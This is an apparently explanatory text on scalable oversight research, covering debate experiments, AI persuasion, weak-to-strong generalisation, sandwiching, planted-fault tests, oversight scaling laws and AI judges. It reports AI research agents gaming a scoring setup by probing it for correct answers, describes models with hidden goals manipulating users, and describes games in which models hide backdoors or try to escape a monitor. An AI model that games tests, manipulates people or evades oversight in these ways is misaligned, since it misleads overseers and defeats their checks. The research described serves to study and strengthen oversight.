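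### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Experiments with human judges need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens. Two debaters read a story and argued over which of two answers to a question about it was correct. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate. The judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay would have given them away.

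The debaters and judges were 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team. For comparison, the researchers held sessions with a single adviser, who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge could question the adviser, but nobody argued the other side.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled because the researchers added the single-adviser sessions several months into the study. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

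When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did not make judges more accurate. They were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its sessions as a single adviser. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and seldom answered its opponent's points. An opponent was also of little use because judges could usually tell without one when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer. It fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

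A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test on similar stories with stronger debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't seen the story chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, so that neither method gave the judge more to read.

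| Experts and judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, AI judge (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% |

Without help, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time and the AI judge 48%, about the same as guessing. The single adviser therefore barely helped the AI judge, though debate helped it considerably.

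Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the correct answer improved more than the side with the wrong one. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because advisers with the wrong answer improved more. This is the strongest experimental evidence for debate as a training method, since training on a judge's approval makes a model more persuasive whether or not the developer wants that. But Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by selecting the best of several arguments, and longer training could teach a model tricks that this selection did not find.

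In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned to a side at random. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed.

The comparison also favours debate because the adviser is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of training on human feedback, and an ordinary assistant would be right more often. Their figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when the human adviser was honest and 60% when the adviser lied. If the adviser were honest nine times in ten and the judges behaved the same way, they would be right on about 85% of questions, much the same as with debate. Debate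 is therefore most valuable when the developer has reason to think that the model often argues for wrong answers, or that training will teach it to.

Judges still made mistakes that better habits could have prevented. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening speech. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

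Overconfidence also lowered judges' scores. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the correct answer, so a judge who was confidently wrong lost far more points than one who was unsure, and each extra round carried a small penalty. By that measure, judges of human debates did slightly better than if they had declared the two answers equally likely and stopped at once. Judges in the other three settings did worse than that, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time. A developer who treats a judge's stated confidence as part of the label should first check whether it matches how often the judge is right.

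### Persuasion with and without an opponent

The debaters in these experiments had limited skill, but the best AI systems are now very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A human judge facing such a system alone would be in a worse position than the judges who questioned Michael and colleagues' student debaters.

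*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that AI models' greater persuasiveness can be harmful because it also works for false claims. In its experiments, AI models persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders did, but telling the truth gave the models less of an advantage than it gave the humans. When people were unsure of their first answer, the models could argue for a falsehood as successfully as for the truth. Falsehoods did relatively badly only with people who were already confident of the right answer. People gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

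These comparisons are between AI systems and people, not between two equally skilled AI systems. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. In its trial, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI system. When the system had a hidden goal, people made the choice that served that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% in the group where a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the person private warnings. The drop was smallest in the hiring task (19 points), where it could have been due to chance.

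When the AI system was honest, however, the second model's warnings led people to make the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the second model too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. The second model didn't have to defend an answer and the first couldn't reply to the warnings, so this wasn't a debate. Still, the experiment shows that a less capable opponent can undo much of a persuader's effect.

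What happens with an equally capable opponent can be worked out from the ratings that Khan and colleagues used. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and rated each model separately for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, its general skill is the same on both sides and cancels out. Only the advantage of having the correct answer remains, and with an advantage of a points the honest side should win with probability

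1 / (1 + 10^(−a/400))

If a is zero, the judge does no better than chance, however good the speeches are. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' AI judge. An equally skilled opponent therefore prevents one side from winning by skill alone, but can't create an advantage for the truth. In Khan and colleagues' tests, that advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. The experiments on single persuaders suggest the opposite, though nobody in them answered the false claims. Which pattern holds for debaters far more skilled than GPT-4-Turbo is still unknown.

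An equally skilled opponent doesn't remove the judge's prejudices either. Suppose the judge already believes the wrong answer. If that belief is worth 300 Elo points to the side defending it, and the truth is worth 200 to the honest side, the honest side wins only 36% of the time. On questions where people share a mistake, debate would then produce more wrong labels than right ones. Irving and colleagues list this among their main worries. They suggest training judges, choosing people who are less prone to bias, or using debate only on questions that judges handle well. They also propose a majority vote of several judges, but that won't help if most of the judges hold the same mistaken belief.

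The experiments with stories could hardly detect this problem, because the judges had no firm views about the plot of a story they had never read. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People have firmer views about medicines, politics and whether an email from their bank looks right.

Using the same model on both sides guarantees that the debaters are equally strong, but it also gives them the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model wrongly treats the "harbour-paper" domain as proof that an email came from the real supplier, neither copy will mention the hyphen, and the bookkeeper won't think to look for it. A model from another company might point it out, but one debater might then be stronger and could win with lies that the other can't refute.

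## Training on the cases people can still judge

Critiques, smaller tasks and debate are all meant to improve the labeller's verdict. A developer can instead leave labellers unaided, train the model on labels that are reliable or at least right more often than wrong, and rely on it to generalise correctly to cases the labellers can't judge. For example, an email provider might train a filter on crude scams that anyone can recognise and hope that it also blocks forgeries that fool most people.

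This could work if the model has already learned most of what it needs. A language model trained on a vast amount of text may already be able to tell a forged invoice from a real one. The labels then only have to show it which distinction the developer cares about, and imperfect labels might be enough for that.

### A weak model as the labeller

To test the idea, researchers need labellers who are clearly worse than the model, and correct answers to score the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of human labellers. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on these labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well the student could have done. Weak-to-strong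 generalisation means the student does better than its supervisor.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (same model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 10 of 20 points, or half the gap.

A student can recover half the gap and still copy most of its supervisor's mistakes. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, this supervisor gets 60 right. The student might keep 56 of those right answers and correct 14 of the 40 mistakes, which gives it 70 right answers. It would still copy the other 26 mistakes, so it would agree with its supervisor on 82 questions. In the experiments too, students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so those students must have copied some errors.

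The measure also doesn't account for what the larger model could do without the labels. If a good prompt alone would have brought that model to 75%, training on the supervisor's labels has made it worse, even though the performance gap recovered is still 50%. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors scored lower than the same model without the training.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
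|---|---|---|
| Classifying text (22 datasets) | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the answers without the preferences |

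The last row is the most worrying, because the reward model in RLHF is trained to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models that surpass people. They don't know why students did so much worse on this task than on text classification. First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, recovered roughly another 10 to 20 points of the gap.

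For chess, the researchers had the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. This worked better than training a much larger model directly on the smallest model's labels, especially for the largest students. The same procedure helped only a little with text classification and did not help with predicting preferences.

### Rewarding the student's confidence

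A student that knows better than its supervisor should sometimes overrule it. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by changing the answer that the student is trained towards. Instead of the supervisor's label alone, they used

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

where α rises from zero to as much as 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives an email a 30% chance of being spam and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the student's answer rounds up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student barely has to change its mind.

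With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median share of the gap that students recovered on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. When the two models were closer in ability, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The method reinforces a confident mistake just as strongly as a confident correct answer, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees. The method also needs an estimate of how common each answer is. The researchers had balanced most of their datasets, and they set the rounding so that half of each batch came out as "yes". Phishing is a small fraction of all mail, so a mail provider that used the same setting would teach its filter to block a lot of legitimate mail.

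### When a student corrects its supervisor

In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the student everything it needed to reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, and the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than the labels.

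Later theory explains more precisely when a student improves on its supervisor. The simplest version measures errors as average squared differences and assumes that the student could learn the correct rule, and that any blend of two rules it could learn is also one it could learn. If the student then learns the rule closest to its supervisor's answers,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

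This follows from geometry if we treat the rules the student can learn as a flat floor and the supervisor as a point above it. The student ends up directly below the supervisor, and the correct rule lies somewhere else on the floor. The three points form a right-angled triangle. Error and disagreement are squared distances here, so by Pythagoras's theorem the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is 0.06. But if the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes exactly, the supervisor is on the floor too, the disagreement is zero, and the student gains nothing.

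*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for models that output probabilities. For classification, it concludes that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student. Calibration is how well the supervisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also warns against training the student for too long.

A developer can't use this guarantee to certify that a student is better than its supervisor, though. Disagreement is easy to measure without correct answers, but it shows improvement only if the assumptions hold. A badly trained student will also disagree with its supervisor.

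The warning about long training fits what Burns and colleagues saw. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On text classification, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but they could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

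### From easy cases to hard ones

If labellers make mistakes mostly on hard items, the developer can label only the easy ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The easy questions included school science for eight- to eleven-year-olds and arithmetic problems with two or three steps, and the hard ones included college science and problems with six or more steps.

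Hase and colleagues compared each model with the same model before training, so as not to credit the labels with what the model could already do. If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 58% after training on easy ones and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions have provided 8 of the 10 points gained from hard ones, or 80% of the benefit. In most of the experiments, the figure was between 70% and 100%. They suggest that easy questions bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this knowledge applies equally to hard ones.

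Hase and colleagues found that easy data can beat hard data when it is cheaper or its labels are more accurate. They cite a finding that people who have or are studying for doctorates get as many as 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. Under the inverse-square rule from the theory of noisy labels, one label that is right 98% of the time is worth nearly six that are right 70% of the time, provided that both kinds of label teach the same thing.

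Chess is a counterexample. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, and the models got better at somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Every label was correct, so leaving out the hard cases can hurt performance even when it removes all the labelling errors. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that the benefit of training on easy cases may shrink when the test cases are much harder than the training cases.

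*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels: It's Not So Easy* (2025) estimates difficulty from which questions AI models get wrong instead of from human ratings. This matters because a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model. Choices about what to label should depend on how often the labellers make mistakes, but how far the model generalizes from those labels may depend more on which questions are hard for the model.

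None of these experiments tested cases beyond human ability. Some people could answer even the "hard" questions, since otherwise the researchers couldn't have scored the models.

### Using unreliable comparisons to repair the examples

Developers usually train an assistant first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when both are unreliable. They used small models to produce flawed examples and comparisons for training larger models on mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions.

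The first stage worked fairly well. Models trained on the flawed examples outperformed the small models that wrote them, though they fell well short of models trained on correct examples. The second stage added little or nothing. It used direct preference optimisation, a form of RLHF that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model over-optimised against the faulty feedback if the researchers let the comparisons change it a lot, but it couldn't unlearn the errors from the first stage if they restricted the changes.

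Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same comparisons. They had the trained model write an alternative to each example and kept whichever version the unreliable judge preferred. They then trained a new model on the improved examples and repeated the process.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a mediocre judge is enough. Suppose 60% of the original examples are correct, 70% of the model's alternatives are correct, and the two are independent. Both are correct 42% of the time, and exactly one is correct 46% of the time. If the judge picks the correct one in 65% of those cases, the share of correct examples rises to

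0.42 + 0.65 × 0.46 ≈ 0.72

Choosing by coin toss would still give 65%, because the alternatives are better on average. But a judge who is systematically fooled and right only 35% of the time would lower the share to 58%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a model that has learned from the flawed examples will repeat some of their flaws.

In all four settings where small models were the supervisors, repairing the examples worked better than preference optimisation. Ye and colleagues report the same result when people working under time limits wrote the examples and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

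### Labels without labellers

Some researchers dispense with human labels altogether and have the model label its own training data. This is called unsupervised elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that the model finds consistent. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each set the score

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − contradictions

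where α is a weight. If the model can predict each of four labels from the other three with 90% probability, the sum is −0.42. If it can predict them with only 60% probability, the sum is −2.04, so the first set wins. Labels that all follow one idea, such as "this solution is correct", are easy to predict from one another. So are labels that call everything correct, which is why the score penalises contradictions. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

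The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks one item at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. They also beat models trained on ordinary human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The correct choice in that last test was the majority opinion of four people, so the test measured how well the models predicted a majority, as with the SpamOrHam votes.

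In another task, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The answers did not depend on opinion, because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five human labellers were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% without their labels, matching its accuracy when it had correct labels.

The method fails when the developer wants something the model doesn't associate with the task. The researchers invented a preference for poems containing the word "sun" and asked the model to pick the better poem without telling it about that preference. The model did no better than chance. A company with unusual rules about what mail it accepts would still have to supply labels.

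Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model trained on such labels. On average, this version scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so they don't measure how often either version was right.

Labels can also be consistent because they track something other than what the developer wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind, along with training on easy cases, on data closer to what a developer would have. In one dataset, each political statement was true or false and also leaned left or right. Most of the methods sorted the statements by politics when asked to sort them by truth. Others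 did worse when a character in the prompt had endorsed one of the solutions to a mathematics problem.

The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for malicious programs among harmless ones. They did not reliably give lower confidence to questions with no definite answer. Combining several methods helped only partly. The tests used Llama models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better. But a developer with no correct answers to check against could not tell if a filter had sorted mail by how professional it looked rather than whether it was genuine.

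### AI agents set to work on the problem

By 2026 AI agents were developing such methods themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes nine agents at Anthropic, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a model with half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered so little.

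Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of that result may come from selecting whatever happened to suit the test. Some agents trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to get the answers, without using any weak supervision.

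The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents' ideas are therefore worth testing, but a developer should not expect 97% from them.

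### Are weak models a fair stand-in for people?

A small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues accept this objection, and their results strengthen it. They made several sets of labels with the same accuracy, for example by putting all the errors on the longest questions or on those the stronger model found hardest. The students' improvement over their labels varied enormously, so results from one kind of mistake can't predict results from another.

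The experiments with people only partly answer the objection. Ye and colleagues' labellers were short of time, and a rushed person makes different mistakes from one who lacks the knowledge. The blog-post task is closer to the real problem, since its labellers were doing their best at something they couldn't do well. Only 54% of their labels were correct, and the model shown those labels fell far short of the 80% it could reach. But this was one task with 48 training labels, and labels barely better than chance would be of little use to any learner.

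A second objection is that the strong model may have already seen human-level answers. Web pages discuss school science at length, so a student that improves on its supervisor's science labels may be repeating what people wrote. Future models may need to apply knowledge that no one has written down. Burns and colleagues reply with an experiment on images. AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, labelled pictures for a model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, while the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that model. This shows that a model can improve on its supervisor without having seen human answers. However, people can recognise everything in those pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can bring out knowledge that people lack.

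The hardest objection to answer is that a model may learn to predict its supervisor, which is also why it is difficult to train a truthful reporter. It is somewhat encouraging that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though their training rewarded copying. But this result may not hold for human supervisors. Nothing in the students' earlier training had prepared them to imitate a small language model, while language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say.

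Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could copy it. The average share of the gap it recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding confidence raised that share to only about 5%, compared with around 80% when confidence was rewarded on the original questions. Developers can at least keep the training data free of anything that reveals the labeller's opinion, such as which folder a user moved a message to. Training without human labels doesn't remove the risk, because a model may still pick up on human beliefs more readily than truth, according to Canavan and colleagues.

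### Choosing which items to label

The developer should first group items by a feature that is visible before anyone labels them, such as whether an email asks for a payment or how long a program is. The developer should then run the same independent check on a sample from each group to see whether the labels are fit to train on.

The developer should train on groups in which almost every label is right. If a group's labels are only better than chance, it needs another check, because the mistakes may follow a pattern. The developer can train a simple model on the checked sample to predict which labels are wrong. If the model can predict this for items it hasn't seen, a stronger model could learn the same pattern, so the developer should divide the group further or leave it out. If it can't, the mistakes may be random, but a small sample isn't enough to rule out a subtle pattern.

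Items whose labels are mostly wrong or impossible to check can still be useful without the labels. Burns and colleagues' student models benefited from training on answers without their ratings, and a spam filter could also learn from unlabelled mail. Any correct labels the developer can afford to buy for these groups of items are valuable for testing and as a few training examples.

Selecting individual labels by the supervisor's confidence has limited use. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the full set of labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. One of the Anthropic agents' methods instead kept the half of the labels that best fitted the student's own measure of which items are similar, and recovered 75% of the gap on the chat task. That method should remove scattered mistakes,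 but not a mistake that labellers make on every forgery of one type, because similar items would all carry the same wrong label.

Finally, the developer trains one version on only the reliable groups and another on both the reliable and doubtful groups, then compares both with the untrained model on hard items whose answers are known. To get such items, a mail provider could ask companies whether 500 payment requests sent in their names were genuine. If a filter trained on crude scams catches no more of the forged requests than it did before training, as happened with the hardest chess puzzles, the provider needs confirmed examples of forged requests to train on and a new set for the next test.

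## Testing the oversight before relying on it

A mail provider can ask a company whether a payment request sent in the company's name is genuine. But nobody can check some of the work that AI systems do, so developers can't test their supervision directly on the cases that worry them most. They can instead choose a task with known answers and hide those answers from the labellers, or plant faults in an AI system's work and count how many the labellers find.

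### Keeping the experts out until the end

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a test that uses a task an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts may use any method to get reliable work out of the model, except consulting the experts or their writing. When they are satisfied, the experts check the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because there will be no experts to check a model that surpasses everyone.

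In Cotra's example, people with no medical training must get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and they cannot consult a doctor or a textbook.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. This second group had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and a different 100 without it. Stored answers took the place of the experts.

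| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points or more above either people or the model alone. They did this by cross-examining the model. Some asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some put each option to it as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it.

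Supervisors also need to know when they are right, and the results on this were worse. The four voters together reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A training set limited to those answers would still have contained about 16 wrong labels.

The experiment was also easier than real supervision. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked, and nobody had trained the assistant to mislead them. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher alone than the others (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). Excluding them makes sense in a test of non-experts, but it makes the model's help look more valuable.

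### Planting faults

Sandwiching needs experts whom the researchers can trust, so it can't cover tasks that are too hard even for the experts. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) recommends a test without this limit. The tester takes a real answer from an AI system and makes it worse in a known way, for example by adding a bug to a program. The original may have faults of its own, but the altered version is certainly worse. The tester discards planted faults that people notice too easily.

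Each labeller then sees either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and works with or without AI help. Nobody sees both versions, because comparing them would reveal the fault.

In this invented example, a tester does this with 400 programs, giving each group of labellers 100 altered programs and 100 originals. A specialist checks every fault the labellers report in the originals.

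| What the labellers reported | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, in 100 altered programs | 40 | 65 |
| Genuine faults, in 100 originals | 8 | 13 |
| False alarms, in the same originals | 4 | 12 |

Help adds 25 percentage points to the share of planted faults found. This gain is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Help also triples the number of false alarms.

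The planted faults give a rough idea of how many genuine ones remain hidden. If labellers with help find 65% of genuine faults, as they did with the planted ones, the 13 they found imply a total of 20, and seven remain. But if they find only 40%, the total is about 33, and about 20 remain.

Genuine faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. A tester can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and usually puts each one in a single place, while a genuine fault may run through the whole design. Training also removes the faults that raters notice and leaves those they overlook, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments with RLHF. In Saunders and colleagues' study, AI critiques helped labellers find flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries to which people had added a subtle flaw. When Leike described the study, an audience member asked whether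 the planted flaws were less subtle than the model's own, and he replied that people may have planted flaws that weren't hard to find.

An alteration can also leave traces, such as a change of style. Another listener objected that labellers might notice these traces without understanding the fault, and Leike agreed that the traces could be difficult to remove. An AI helper may be especially good at recognising text that another AI system has altered. Testers can reduce the problem by making harmless changes to the originals too, and by counting a fault as found only if the labeller explains it.

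Planted faults are better for comparing two kinds of help than for predicting how many real faults labellers will catch. A catch rate measured on planted faults is best treated as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

### When the model outgrows its overseer

Supervision that passes these tests with today's model may fail with a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly that happens. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it:

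- In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its tests, and another has to notice it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates the story and decides who won.

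The researchers gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and compared both with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern, but in the four oversight games they mostly saw only part of it.

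The slopes differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents hardly changed. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case because the attackers improved faster than the reviewers. However, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

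Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. A single check across the whole gap has a 50% chance of success. Two checks across 200 points each succeed with a probability of 76%, and the chance that both do is

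0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58

With three checks, the success rate falls slightly, to 56%, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, one check would succeed 9% of the time and two only 6%, so adding checks would make oversight less reliable.

"Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, a gap equivalent to ten-to-one odds on Chatbot Arena. With the best number of oversight steps for each game, the estimated success rates are 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is much higher only because its judge would be right half the time by random guessing, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

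The estimates assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the models tested, that the checks fail independently of one another, and that a model that passes its check can be trusted to oversee the next model. Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive, and the resulting deception may not resemble deception learned in training. Chatbot Arena ratings come from users' votes, so they partly measure how well a model pleases people.

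For these reasons the percentages aren't forecasts for any real system. The method is still useful because a developer can repeat it on its own task, with a series of older, weaker models as overseers. If they catch 90% of planted faults when the gap is small, 80% when it is larger and 65% when it is larger still, the developer should expect a similar decline in its current overseer's catch rate as the models it checks improve.

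### Having an AI model mark the answers

All these tests need correct answers, which are expensive, so developers often ask another AI model whether an answer is right. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they use such verdicts for model comparison, reward models and training data filtering. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most systems treat an AI judge's verdicts as ground truth or correct them only by rules of thumb.

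A judge that is weaker than the models it assesses can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks a model's answer as right if it matches the judge's own. Model A is right on those 80% and another 5%, so its true accuracy is 85%. On the remaining 15% it gives the same wrong answers as the judge, which raises its score to 95%. Model B is right on the same 80% and another 15%, for a true accuracy of 95%, but the judge scores it at only 85% because it marks that extra 15% as wrong.

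Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, examine a common remedy. The judge marks a large number of answers, people find the correct marks for a small random sample, and the developer calculates

estimated accuracy = judge's average mark + average of (correct mark − judge's mark) in the sample

If the judge approves 94% of 100,000 answers, and in the sample it approves 94% when only 90% are right, the estimate comes down to 90%. On average this removes the judge's bias. The remaining question is how many correct labels the judge saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible way of combining the two sources, each correct label is worth at most

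1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers, provided the marks are right at least half the time. Each label then counts for at most two, so a judge no better than the model can at most halve the number of correct labels the developer needs.

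Suppose the judge and the model each answer 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The judge rejects 90 of the model's 100 wrong answers, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 right ones, so half its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, ρ², is 0.39. With the judge's verdicts, a developer who would have needed 1,000 correct labels needs about 610.

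In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, yes-or-no marks from an AI judge rarely saved as much as half the labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The bound also doesn't apply if judging is substantially easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

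The proof also covers human judges. If paid raters grade a model's answers and are right less often than the model, a developer can collect millions of their judgments and still need at least half as many expert labels as it would without the raters.

### Models that make the same mistakes

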